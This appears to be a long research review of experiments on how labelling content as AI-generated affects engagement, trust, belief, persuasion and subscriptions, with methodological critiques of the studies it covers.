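Participants in experiments usually notice a label that they might scroll past on a phone, and the questions make them think about it, which inflates the label's effect. They may also behave differently because they know they are being studied, a problem known as the Hawthorne effect.

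The rating scale also makes it hard to infer real likes from stated intentions. Real likes are rare, and August assumes that only about 3% of viewers respond to a post at all. Rating your likelihood of liking a post at 3 out of 7 doesn't mean you like three posts in seven. A label can lower average intentions without changing the number of likes if it only moves people from "very unlikely" to "extremely unlikely", and it can cut likes sharply while barely moving the average if it puts off the few who were about to click.

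Researchers can get round these problems by experimenting on the platform itself. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes studies that use ordinary features such as posts or advertisements, so people respond without knowing they are in an experiment. Researchers have less control in these studies, because the platform's software still determines how widely each version is distributed.

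*The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers. Virtual influencers are computer-generated characters that promote products. Disclosing that AI was behind them reduced link clicks and the number of people who watched at least three seconds of the video. But among people who had interacted with virtual influencers before, a highly realistic character with a disclosure drew more engagement than a less human-looking one. So the penalty appears in real behaviour as well as in questionnaires, and it may depend on whether people expected a human.

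That experiment is the cleanest evidence that disclosure changes what people do, but a virtual influencer is very different from text. It imitates a whole person, and learning that the person doesn't exist is more surprising than learning that a chatbot polished a paragraph.

### Missing, misplaced and unseen labels

Studies of existing posts depend on the labels that platforms and creators apply, which are unreliable. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a report by the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined AI images and videos in TikTok and Instagram search results. On TikTok, 58% of the AI content in the first sample and 41% in the second had no label. The Instagram sample contained only 13 AI posts, three of which had labels. Engagement on TikTok did not differ significantly between labelled and unlabelled AI content.

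Kuipers (2025) examined more than 12,000 TikTok and YouTube Shorts videos for a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*. Labelled and unlabelled videos differed so little in likes, comments and shares per view that Kuipers treats the differences as negligible, though labelled TikTok videos had a higher median view count. Many TikTok videos that needed a label under the platform's rules had none, while many labelled YouTube videos did not meet YouTube's criteria for a label.

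That exception doesn't show that labels attract viewers, since creators with large audiences may, for example, be more careful about the rules. The near-zero differences are also hard to interpret because Kuipers found the videos through hashtags such as #aiart and #aivideo. Most of the creators had therefore already announced their use of AI, with or without the official label, and their audience presumably likes AI content or at least expects it. A comparison within this group provides little evidence of how followers react to an AI label on a video they had assumed was real footage.

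When some AI posts are unlabelled, it is also unclear what the labelled posts are being compared with. Suppose a label always reduces likes by exactly 8%. The table shows the gap a researcher would see between labelled AI posts and all unlabelled posts, depending on how many of the unlabelled posts are AI. In one column, unlabelled AI posts are 10% less popular than human posts, and in the other they are 10% more popular.

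| Unlabelled posts (invented example) | AI posts less popular | AI posts more popular |
|---|---|---|
| All human | −17% | +1% |
| Half human, half AI | −13% | −4% |
| All AI | −8% | −8% |

The label's effect is the same in every cell, but the measured gap ranges from a large penalty to a slight gain. Only a comparison of labelled AI posts with unlabelled ones gives the right answer, and only if creators label at random, which they don't. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI content under EU law, notes that a fall in engagement could discourage disclosure. If the creators who expect to lose the most engagement leave the label off, the comparison will underestimate the penalty.

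A before-and-after study avoids much of this, but if the researchers count every AI post after the rule as labelled, the posts without labels dilute the result. With 58% of labels missing, a true penalty of about 17% would look like 7%, since 0.42 × 17% ≈ 7%. With 41% missing, a true penalty of about 12% would also look like 7%. If the researchers count only posts with labels, they avoid this dilution, but creators' choices about when to disclose affect the comparison again.

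Labels that viewers don't notice also dilute the measured effect. The average effect is roughly the share of viewers who notice the label multiplied by its effect on them. If a quarter of viewers notice, a 7% fall overall means a 28% fall among those who do. AI Forensics found that TikTok creators often disclosed AI only in a long list of hashtags, which the app hides until the viewer expands it. Most of the YouTube labels that Kuipers found were in the expanded video description, where few people look.

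Wessel told Sørensen that many platforms make their labels easy to overlook, and cited Meta figures in which only about 0.006% of users engaged with an AI label. That figure doesn't measure how many people noticed the label, because someone can read it without tapping it. Nearly everyone in an experiment sees the label, which probably partly explains why Seeger and colleagues found much larger losses than Carney and colleagues did on TikTok.

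Platforms are now making labels easier to see. In May 2026, YouTube announced that it would put them directly below the player on standard videos and over the picture in Shorts. TikTok adds some labels automatically, and Rodrigue reports that it has labelled more than a billion videos. If the penalty depends on viewers noticing the label, it should grow on YouTube after the change, especially for videos whose label used to be in the description. Researchers could test this without guessing which earlier videos used AI, because those videos already had a label that few people saw.

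## Do AI labels change what readers believe or will pay for?

Likes are weak evidence of whether readers believed a post. Belief matters more than engagement for news and political argument, because a label that makes people doubt a true report can do harm even if it doesn't reduce clicks. In most experiments, AI labels make readers trust news slightly less but have little measurable effect on their opinions about the issue. Very few researchers have tested whether this loss of trust affects subscriptions.

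### Headlines and articles

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people. In the first, 1,976 Americans saw sixteen news stories laid out like Facebook posts, half true and half false. For each story, some people saw the original headline and others saw a version ChatGPT wrote. Participants rated either how accurate the headlines were or how likely they would be to share them, on a scale from 1 to 6.

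Labelling ChatGPT's headlines as AI-generated lowered their ratings by 0.17 points, about a third of the 0.56-point drop that a "False" label caused for false headlines. The AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by about the same amount. Headlines written by people also lost between 0.12 and 0.20 points when the researchers wrongly labelled them as AI-generated. The label therefore made readers slightly more doubtful of any headline that carried it, but didn't help them tell true headlines from false ones.

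Without labels, readers rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals. The label lowered the ratings of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points, nearly erasing the difference, much as in Haverals and Martin's test of literary style.

The second experiment, in March 2024, tested why readers rate labelled headlines lower. The 3,003 participants, from the United States and Britain, rated ten of the sixteen stories, because the other six were out of date. Some participants first read a definition of "AI-generated". The label had no reliable effect on participants told it meant that AI had only polished a journalist's article or drafted it from a journalist's sources. When participants were told it meant that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, the label lowered ratings about as much as it did with no definition. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people who see a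 label without a definition assume full automation.

The researchers assigned the definitions at random, so this is stronger evidence about the cause than a mediation analysis would be, although the differences are only about a tenth of a point. The result also suggests that news readers forgive AI assistance more easily than the fiction readers in Raj and colleagues' experiments did.

In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon had 1,483 Americans each read a full article produced by an automated news service, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. The byline named an invented publisher, "Intelligent Press". Readers who saw an AI label rated the publisher's trustworthiness 5.5 out of 10, while those who saw no label rated it 5.9. The two groups' ratings of the article's accuracy and fairness hardly differed.

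The loss of trust occurred mainly among people who already trusted the news and knew most about how journalists work. People who distrusted the news had little trust to lose. Adding a list of sources to the article removed most of the loss. The publisher was invented, so the result may not fully apply to a real newspaper, whose readers already have an opinion of it. The publisher's name may also have hinted at AI, since 18.6% of the comments from readers who saw no label mentioned AI. If some of those readers already suspected AI, the experiment understates the label's effect.

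Most of these experiments recruit online volunteers, who tend to know more about AI than the general public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, instead used a panel recruited from a random sample of British addresses. In mid-2024, 3,861 people read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page designed to look like BBC News. For about half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it.

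The table compares the three studies by dividing each fall in ratings by the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers.

| Study | What readers rated | Fall caused by the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | Accuracy of headlines | 4.2% of the scale |
| Altay and Gilardi, second experiment | Accuracy of headlines | 2.4% |
| Toff and Simon | Trust in the publisher | 4% |
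| Toff and Simon | Accuracy of the article | 1% (not reliable) |
| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy of the article | 4.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Interest in the policy | 3.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Support for the policy | 0.6% (not reliable) |

The reliable drops in ratings are all between 2% and 4% of the scale. The two studies of whole articles disagree about accuracy, perhaps because they asked different questions. Toff and Simon let readers rate the publisher. Wang and colleagues did not, so readers who disliked the label could show it only by rating the article lower. The imitation BBC page may also have raised readers' expectations, so that a line about ChatGPT disappointed them.

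Wang and colleagues also gave half of their readers a short, neutral explanation of generative AI before the article. They expected this to make the label more damaging, but it made the label less damaging. Judging from their figures, the label lowered accuracy ratings by about 0.24 points on the five-point scale among readers without the explanation, and by only about 0.08 among those who had read it. Just over half of the people who read the explanation said they had heard little or nothing about generative AI in recent months, or were unsure. If unfamiliarity caused much of the penalty, the penalty should have shrunk since 2024. But the explanation also mentioned that news media already use AI, so it may have worked by making the practice seem normal rather than by making the technology familiar.

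Surveys that ask people how a label affects them can make the effect look larger than it does in experiments. In Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, newsrooms put disclosures on real stories, and 42% of respondents said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, 62.3% of participants expected labels to make headlines seem less true to them. These percentages count everyone who reported or expected some loss of trust, however small, and the average loss in the experiments is small.

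In news, the penalty seems to depend on credibility. Lee, Jhang and Baek (2025), in *AI-Generated News Content*, found that readers were less inclined to like articles they knew AI had written. Using mediation analysis, they attributed this to lower credibility rather than lower authenticity, the factor Raj and colleagues favoured for fiction. The difference makes sense, since people read news mainly to find out what happened. But mediation analysis has the same weakness here as it did for fiction.

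### Less trusted but just as persuasive

The label barely changed support for basic income in Wang and colleagues' experiment. However, the researchers didn't ask about support before people read the article, and everyone read one, so the results don't show how far it persuaded anyone, with or without the label. If it changed nobody's mind, the label had no persuasive effect to reduce.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues avoided this problem in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* by measuring opinions before and after people read a message. Each of 1,601 Americans read about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers chose little-discussed policies so that people would be open to persuasion. AI wrote every message, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They told some readers that an expert AI model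 had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than readers who saw no label and 1.04 points less than readers who saw the human label. Neither difference was statistically reliable. Nearly all the readers who saw the AI label believed it. Among those who saw no label, 31% thought AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. The label therefore changed what most readers believed about the author but had hardly any effect on how much the message persuaded them.

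The paper's title is a little stronger than its data justify. Given the margin of error, the AI label could have reduced persuasion by up to 1.7 points compared with no label (about 18% of the message's effect), or by up to 2.9 points compared with the human label (about 30%). When the researchers left out readers who didn't believe their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Older readers' views shifted about three points less with the AI label than with the human one.

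Readers in this experiment did not rate the labelled message as less accurate either, so this isn't a case of people trusting a text less but finding it equally persuasive. That may be because the label described the author as an "expert AI model" trained in US policy, which is more flattering than naming ChatGPT, as Wang and colleagues did.

A text could lose trust and still persuade, partly because readers can weigh an argument without trusting its author. For example, a reader may doubt that a drug sells for exactly half the price in another country and still accept that importing it would save money. When readers are asked whether a text is accurate, the author's reliability matters more, because they usually can't check the claims themselves. If this is right, labels should do the most damage to texts that depend on the author's word, such as eyewitness reports. Gallegos and colleagues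 make a similar point about their own messages, which were logical and full of evidence.

The other reason is that the loss of persuasion may be too small to detect. Suppose that persuasion is proportional to perceived accuracy, and that a label lowers an article's accuracy score from 60 to 56 out of 100, or about 7%. A message that would have moved opinion by 9.74 points would then move it by about 9.1. Gallegos and colleagues designed their experiment, with about 500 people per label, to detect a difference of three points. Detecting a difference of 0.65 points would take more than 10,000 people per label. Labels could therefore reduce persuasion by the same proportion as trust without any of these experiments detecting it.

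Other research on persuasion is mixed. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites an analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people, which found that AI and human communicators changed attitudes and behaviour equally well, though AI changed people's stated intentions less. But a review of health research, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, describes a study in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, and strong arguments made up for only part of the loss. The review also describes an experiment in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model, and their belief fell more if they thought they were talking to a human. People may need to trust the source more when their health is at stake.

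### True and false posts

*Visible sources and invisible risks*, by Lin and Zhang, tested AI labels in China in 2024 and found that they made misinformation harder to spot, the opposite of what supporters of labelling often hope. Lin and Zhang had GPT-4 write eight posts about food safety and disease prevention in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. Four posts were true, and four repeated rumours that a Chinese science organisation had debunked. A red notice was randomly added to some posts, warning that they had been "detected as being generated by AI". The 433 participants knew that some posts were false, and rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

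The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false posts. Lin and Zhang don't state the size of the rise directly, but their coefficients imply about 0.7 points, or 18% of the scale. This rise is more than four times the largest fall in the table of news experiments.

They suggest that readers see machines as objective, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, but also as cold, which hurts a true explanation that would benefit from a human expert. For this to be right, the same label would have to affect true and false posts in opposite ways, even though readers can only guess which posts are true.

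A simpler possibility is that the notice made readers less sure of their own judgement, so they gave ratings nearer the middle of the scale. Lin and Zhang had selected true posts that scored above 3.5 in a trial run and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so uncertainty would lower the ratings of true posts and raise those of false ones.

Altay and Gilardi, with more than ten times as many participants, found that labels lowered ratings for true and false headlines alike. Lin and Zhang think more favourable attitudes to AI in China may explain the difference. Their data partly support this, since participants with more negative attitudes marked true posts down more when they were labelled. But Lin and Zhang used only eight posts, so one or two unusual ones could strongly affect the result, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment in another country with the same materials.

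### Posts without a label

Labels may also change how people see unlabelled posts. Research on fact-checking has found that when platforms mark only some false stories as false, people become more likely to believe the unmarked ones, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. AI labels could have a similar effect, since no platform catches all AI content and readers may take a missing label as a sign that a post is authentic.

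Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether labels on images change what people believe. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, mostly about politics. Six had real news photographs, and six had pictures that AI had generated or altered, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. One group saw no labels. Two other groups saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random. The labels read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. For each post, participants judged whether the event had really happened.

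Both labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations, while belief in the unlabelled pictures rose by about a fifth as much. On these figures, partial labelling would lower total belief in fakes unless unlabelled fakes outnumbered labelled ones by more than five to one. AI Forensics found labels on roughly half of the AI content in its TikTok samples, which is well within that limit. But the effect on unlabelled pictures may change when labels are rarer than in the experiment, where a quarter of the posts had one.

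A much larger study, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, supports the finding. In two experiments with 11,044 people, labelling only some content made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels on AI images also made people less willing to believe and share the accompanying posts, even true ones, apparently because they took the label as a warning about the post's claim.

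AI labels seem to reduce belief more than engagement. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI images lowered belief by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The labels lowered the stated likelihood of liking or sharing a post by 0.09 to 0.17 standard deviations, and had no reliable effect on commenting.

It is less clear that unlabelled text benefits in the same way. Altay and Gilardi found no reliable change in how people rated unlabelled headlines when other headlines had AI labels. Their second experiment was a weak test because they told everyone, including the group that saw no labels, that any AI-generated headline would be labelled, so both groups had the same reason to think an unlabelled headline was written by a human. They did not give this instruction in their first experiment, which also found no effect. A missing label may matter less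 for a headline than for a picture because readers rarely suspect that a headline is AI-generated, whereas many people now wonder whether a striking picture is real.

### Newsletters and subscriptions

Readers' suspicion of AI images extends to real news photographs. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article from The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. The article had either a news agency's photograph of protests in California or a nearly identical AI image. Some readers saw a photo credit or an AI label under the picture, and others saw neither. Readers chose whether to receive the site's weekly newsletter before they were asked whether they thought the picture was AI-generated.

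| Picture | Thought it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Photograph, with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Neither the AI image nor the label reliably changed how many people requested the newsletter. But people who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to request the newsletter, even when the image was a real photograph.

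The researchers conclude that AI images attract readers who don't notice them and put off readers who do, but the first claim is misleading. Among people who guessed wrong about whether their image was AI-generated, those who saw the AI image asked for the newsletter more often than those who saw the photograph. The first group thought they were looking at a photograph and the second thought they were looking at an AI image, so the comparison only repeats the finding that people prefer pictures they believe are real.

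Belief may not have caused the 10-point gap, either. The researchers did not assign beliefs at random, and people who found the article unconvincing may have both declined the newsletter and guessed that the picture was fake. Kadoma and colleagues' hiring experiments had the same problem.

The experiment also provides little evidence about labels that people notice. The share of readers who thought the AI image was AI-generated was only about 6 percentage points higher with the label. Even if that belief lowers demand by 10 points, the label would lower demand by only about 0.6 points, and the experiment could not reliably detect changes smaller than about 5.5 points. The newsletter was free, so requests for it are weak evidence of what people would pay for.

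*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about real subscriptions from an experiment at the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The experiment tested the effect of reminding readers about AI fakes, and the newspaper's own articles carried no AI labels. In early 2025, it gave 17,199 readers, most of them subscribers, one of two online quizzes. One asked them to pick out AI-generated images from pairs of pictures, and they got 28% of the questions right. The other asked which countries some photographs came from, and they got 88% right.

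The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations. It also lowered trust in every news source the researchers asked about, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. Trust fell by a much smaller proportion for the more respected sources, as the table shows (the maximum score is 3).

| Source | Trust after the photo quiz | Fall after the AI quiz | Fall as a share of trust |
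|---|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | 0.019 | 0.7% |
| Public broadcasters ARD and ZDF | 2.80 | 0.023 | 0.8% |
| *Bild*, a tabloid | 0.82 | 0.049 | 6% |
| Instagram | 0.76 | 0.047 | 6% |
| TikTok | 0.26 | 0.020 | 8% |
| X | 0.25 | 0.031 | 12% |

In the three days after the quiz, readers who had taken the AI version visited the newspaper's site about 2.5% more often than the others. Five months later, they were about 1.1 percentage points more likely to still be subscribers, with roughly a third fewer cancellations. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers compare sources. If AI makes all sources less reliable but harms a careful newspaper less than a social media feed, the newspaper becomes more valuable relative to the alternatives, even to readers who trust it slightly less than before. The pattern in the table fits this explanation.

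The subscription result is less secure than the change in attitudes. It comes from 6,158 readers whose accounts the researchers could follow, with roughly 90 cancellations in one group and 125 in the other. The increase in visits was statistically reliable only for the first five days, but the gap in subscriptions kept growing for months, which is hard to explain if the quiz had only a brief effect. When asked how much they would pay for news, the two groups gave the same answer. One of the four researchers works for the newspaper, and the result makes the newspaper look good.

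The finding applies to a newspaper that readers see as a refuge from AI fakes. If the newspaper put AI labels on its own articles, it would probably lose some of that advantage, but the experiment did not test this.

A trial now under way could show how newspaper readers respond to AI articles outside a survey. Brottrager (2025) registered the experiment, *AI in the Newsroom*, in which a regional newspaper will randomly show its readers articles by journalists, by language models or by both together, all based on the same scientific sources. It will run until August 2027 and measure clicks and reading time, with about 232,700 opportunities to click on an article. Some readers will see a human-written headline above an AI article, which should help separate the appeal of the headline from that of the text. With ten articles, the researchers expect to detect changes of 2% to 3% in reading time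 but only changes of about 10% or more in clicks, so they could miss a drop as large as the 7% that Carney and colleagues found on TikTok. The public registration doesn't mention an AI label, so the trial may measure only how readers respond to undisclosed AI text.

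## Why does knowing about AI use put readers off, and can better disclosure prevent it?

Whether an author or a newspaper can disclose AI use without losing readers' goodwill depends on what readers object to. A promise that a person checked the facts should help if readers worry about mistakes, but not if they mind that no person meant what the text says.

### Four explanations for the penalty

Readers who know that AI was used may find a text less authentic, meaning that it no longer expresses what a particular person thinks or feels. They may also believe that the author made less effort, or expect the content to be less accurate. They may regard AI use as illegitimate, meaning improper by the standards of a job or a relationship, however good the result. These explanations overlap, since someone who has a chatbot write a condolence letter seems both lazy and insincere. But they lead to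 different predictions about which texts readers will penalise and what would help.

| Explanation | Texts that should suffer most | What should shrink the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Less authentic | Personal and emotional writing | AI that only edits the author's own words, or a message that doesn't pretend to come from a person |
| Less effort | Anything readers expect an author to work at | Evidence of hard work, with or without AI |
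| Illegitimate | Work with strong customs about who should do it | Rules or habits that make AI use normal |
| Less accurate | News, health advice and other factual text | Human checking, listed sources, more reliable AI |

Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because readers also mark down poems and stories, which have few facts to get wrong. Even for factual text, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* cites some experiments in which labels lowered perceived accuracy or quality and others in which they made no reliable difference. Authenticity explains the penalty for a thank-you note well, but not why people also object to AI in tasks that involve no self-expression, such as marking students' work.

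### Thirteen experiments on trust

The marking example comes from *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025) by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that they ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In each experiment, participants judged someone who had or hadn't disclosed using AI for a task. The tasks included emails, job application letters, tax refund estimates and graphic design, according to *I Use AI at Work*, the researchers' summary for the business school EGADE.

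Disclosure lowered trust in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less for disclosing it. Raj and colleagues found that disclosure lowered ratings of stories and poems by an average of 6.2%. Disclosure may therefore harm opinions of the person who uses AI more than opinions of the text, although the studies used different rating scales.

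Schilke and Reimann favour a loss of legitimacy as the explanation. People expect writing, teaching and design to involve a person's own judgement. Someone who admits to leaving part of that judgement to a machine has departed from the usual way of doing the job, which makes people wary of relying on them.

The researchers then tested whether anything would remove the penalty. Gentler wording didn't, whether the discloser said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the AI's output. Trust also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or required. Any credit for volunteering the information, or leniency towards people who had to disclose it, was too small to cancel the loss.

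More surprisingly, disclosure lowered trust even among participants who already knew about the AI, which suggests that the harm doesn't come only from learning about it. Perhaps the statement made them think about AI use they would otherwise have overlooked. Zhu and Molnar's readers likewise knew that people use chatbots but didn't consider that the message in front of them might have been written with one.

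Trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use, for example with an AI detector, and less when people disclosed it themselves. University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), an article by the two researchers, concludes that being upfront may therefore be the better policy. People exposed by others have both used AI and hidden it, so the extra loss of trust probably reflects the concealment.

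People who liked technology, or who thought AI was accurate, penalised disclosure less. The result for people who thought AI was accurate gives some support to the accuracy explanation, even though the researchers interpret these experiments as evidence for the legitimacy explanation. Familiarity with AI and frequent use of it made no reliable difference. All the participants were judging strangers, and people might penalise a long-time colleague less.

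### What mediation analysis cannot settle

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up, divides legitimacy into three parts: whether a person's way of working seems typical, whether they seem committed to the job, and whether they seem authentic. This makes the theory more specific but harder to distinguish from rival explanations based on effort and authenticity, because commitment is largely a matter of effort and authenticity is now part of legitimacy.

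The researchers first asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who says that she now uses ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Of these, 76 had concerns about whether this was appropriate and 54 (42%) had none. The 76 then explained how the acquaintance's behaviour violated each kind of legitimacy. Their answers matched the theory, but the questions had largely suggested them. One question defined legitimacy as being accepted and seen as "common practice", and people replied that using ChatGPT was not common practice. The researchers acknowledge that their prompts made the answers somewhat less spontaneous.

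In the experiment, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a notice in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Half saw that ChatGPT had drafted the notice, and the rest saw only a loading wheel. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation.

Participants had also rated how typical, committed and authentic the director seemed, and the researchers ran a separate mediation analysis for each rating. Typicality accounted for 0.37 points of the 0.43-point fall in trust (86%), authenticity for 0.52 (121%) and commitment for 0.63 (147%). These shares add up to more than 350%, so they can't all be separate causes. The analyses that Raj and colleagues ran on stories had the same problem.

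A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that disclosure lowers people's general opinion of the director, G, by one point, and that their ratings of authenticity (A) and trust (T) are both just this opinion plus random error:

A = G + e₁ and T = G + e₂

Here authenticity has no influence on trust. Suppose opinions within each group have a variance of 1 and the error in A has a variance of 0.25. Among people who saw the same notice, those who rate authenticity one point higher then rate trust 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 points higher on average. Mediation analysis multiplies this 0.8 by the one-point fall in authenticity and attributes 80% of the lost trust to authenticity, although the true share is zero.

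Schilke and Reimann also propose that people first notice that AI use is unusual, then begin to doubt the commitment and authenticity of the person using it. Because the researchers assigned disclosure at random, their experiment shows that disclosure lowered each rating. As they acknowledge, it can't show that one rating changed another, because they measured typicality, commitment and authenticity but did not manipulate them.

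### Changing the suspected cause

A better test changes only the suspected cause and keeps everything else the same. To test effort, researchers could tell some readers that the author spent three hours working with the AI and others that it took three minutes. To test legitimacy, they could say that the author's employer encourages AI use or forbids it. To test accuracy, they could tell some readers that an independent fact-checker had approved the text. If the penalty changes with one of these factors, that factor matters. Several experiments have come close to this design.

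Readers may be put off partly because they think people who use AI put in less effort. In Carney and colleagues' experiment, naming a Photoshop tool made viewers see more effort and feel no less connected to the creator. McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* compared creators who had worked with AI to creators who had worked with another person. Both groups had help, so the comparison controls for any general dislike of shared credit. Across three experiments and a field survey, people rated the work about the same but judged the creators who used AI more harshly and thought they had put in less effort.

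*Authenticity.* *The AI-Authorship Effect* reports seven preregistered experiments on marketing messages. When people believed that AI had written an emotional message, they were less loyal to the company and less willing to speak well of it. The penalty was weaker for factual messages, the opposite of what we would expect if readers were objecting to inaccuracy. It was also weaker when AI had only edited the message, which fits nearly every explanation. The most informative result is that the penalty weakened when the message was signed by the AI. An AI signature removes the pretence that a person felt what the message expressed, without adding effort or making the contents more reliable. This is good evidence for the authenticity explanation, at least for texts that express feelings.

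*Legitimacy.* People also seem to care why someone used AI. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment by Li and Lu on AI-generated news images. People responded better when the news organisation explained that it used the images to protect someone's privacy than when it said it was saving money or merely disclosed the AI. Giving a reason doesn't change the picture or the effort behind it, so it presumably changed how acceptable the practice seemed. Even with the privacy explanation, people trusted the organisation less than when it used photographs.

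Each of these experiments supports a different explanation, and they used different material (videos, creative work, advertising and news images). The explanations may all be partly right, and their importance may depend on the text.

### The purpose of the writing

The best evidence for this comes from before-and-after ratings of authors that Nakano and colleagues collected in Japan. The 18 texts had six purposes: to persuade, to keep up a relationship, to reflect on one's own life, to describe, to explore an idea and to imagine. Each reader saw four texts and was told that AI had written a different share of each, with the sentences attributed to AI highlighted. In fact, GPT-4o had written all the texts.

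The more AI use the researchers disclosed, the lower readers rated the author, whatever the purpose. Compared with descriptive texts, such as an encyclopaedia entry or a tutorial, personal messages, such as a letter to a friend in hospital, had the largest drops on three of the four traits in the table. The figures come from the study's statistical model and seem to apply to an average reader and an average share of AI.

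| Change in the author's rating, in points on a 7-point scale | Descriptive texts | Personal messages |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Caring | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Likability | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Competence | −0.6 | −0.3 |

Competence is the exception, probably because a letter to a sick friend doesn't test the writer's expertise. But a reader who learns that AI wrote an encyclopaedia entry may wonder how much the author knows, because writing one does require expertise.

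Readers also explained their ratings in their own words. GPT-5 sorted 929 comments by theme, and two of the researchers checked the sorting. The table counts the comments that gave a reason for thinking less of the author.

| Reason | Descriptive texts | Personal messages | All six purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts about credibility or expertise | 39 | 7 | 144 |
| Mechanical or unnatural style | 22 | 21 | 132 |
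| Too little effort by the author | 11 | 10 | 103 |
| Wrong occasion for using AI | 4 | 29 | 82 |
| Lost warmth or sincerity | 7 | 22 | 71 |

For descriptive texts, readers mostly gave reasons related to accuracy. For personal messages, they complained that the text was insincere (authenticity) or that AI had no place in it (legitimacy). They complained about effort most often for fiction and personal reflections such as diary entries.

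People are not always right about why they changed their minds, as the comments on style show. Readers had read and rated the text before they learned about the AI, and the text did not change afterwards. Some had thought it well written until then. Some readers who were told that a text involved no AI praised the human author's sincerity and skill, although GPT-4o had written that text too. Their beliefs about the author evidently changed how the prose sounded to them.

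Readers with more confidence in their own AI skills were more forgiving. This seems to conflict with Schilke and Reimann's finding that familiarity made no difference. Both findings could hold if leniency depends on a favourable attitude to AI, which also made people more lenient in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. In Nakano and colleagues' study, the readers who expressed admiration for the AI also reported well above-average AI skills.

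If readers' reasons for objecting to AI use do differ by the text's purpose, a single standard disclosure can't address all of them. Saying that a person checked the facts addresses the main worry about a news report or a tutorial. It doesn't help with a letter of encouragement, because readers there object to any use of AI, and possibly no wording would satisfy them. One of Nakano and colleagues' participants doubted the sincerity of an apology letter in which AI had supposedly written only 10% of the text.

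### More detail and clearer wording

Newspapers can disclose AI use with a brief label or a full account of what the AI did. Prajod, Cools and colleagues compared the two in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a laboratory study from January 2026. Their 3 × 2 × 2 design varied the disclosure (none, one line or a detailed paragraph), the subject (politics or lifestyle) and how much ChatGPT had contributed to the article (a little or a lot).

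The analysis covered 34 of the 40 people recruited. Everyone read four articles without disclosures, then eight more with disclosures, which were one line long for some readers and detailed for the rest. After each article, readers could spend a token to see its source. After each set of four, they said whether they would subscribe to the invented outlet that had published them.

| Measure | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
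|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (maximum 15) | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Readers who would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Trust and subscriptions were about the same with a one-line disclosure as with none, and lower with a detailed one. Readers checked sources more often after either kind of disclosure. Prajod and colleagues had treated source-checking as a sign of distrust, but in interviews people more often said they checked because they were interested in the topic.

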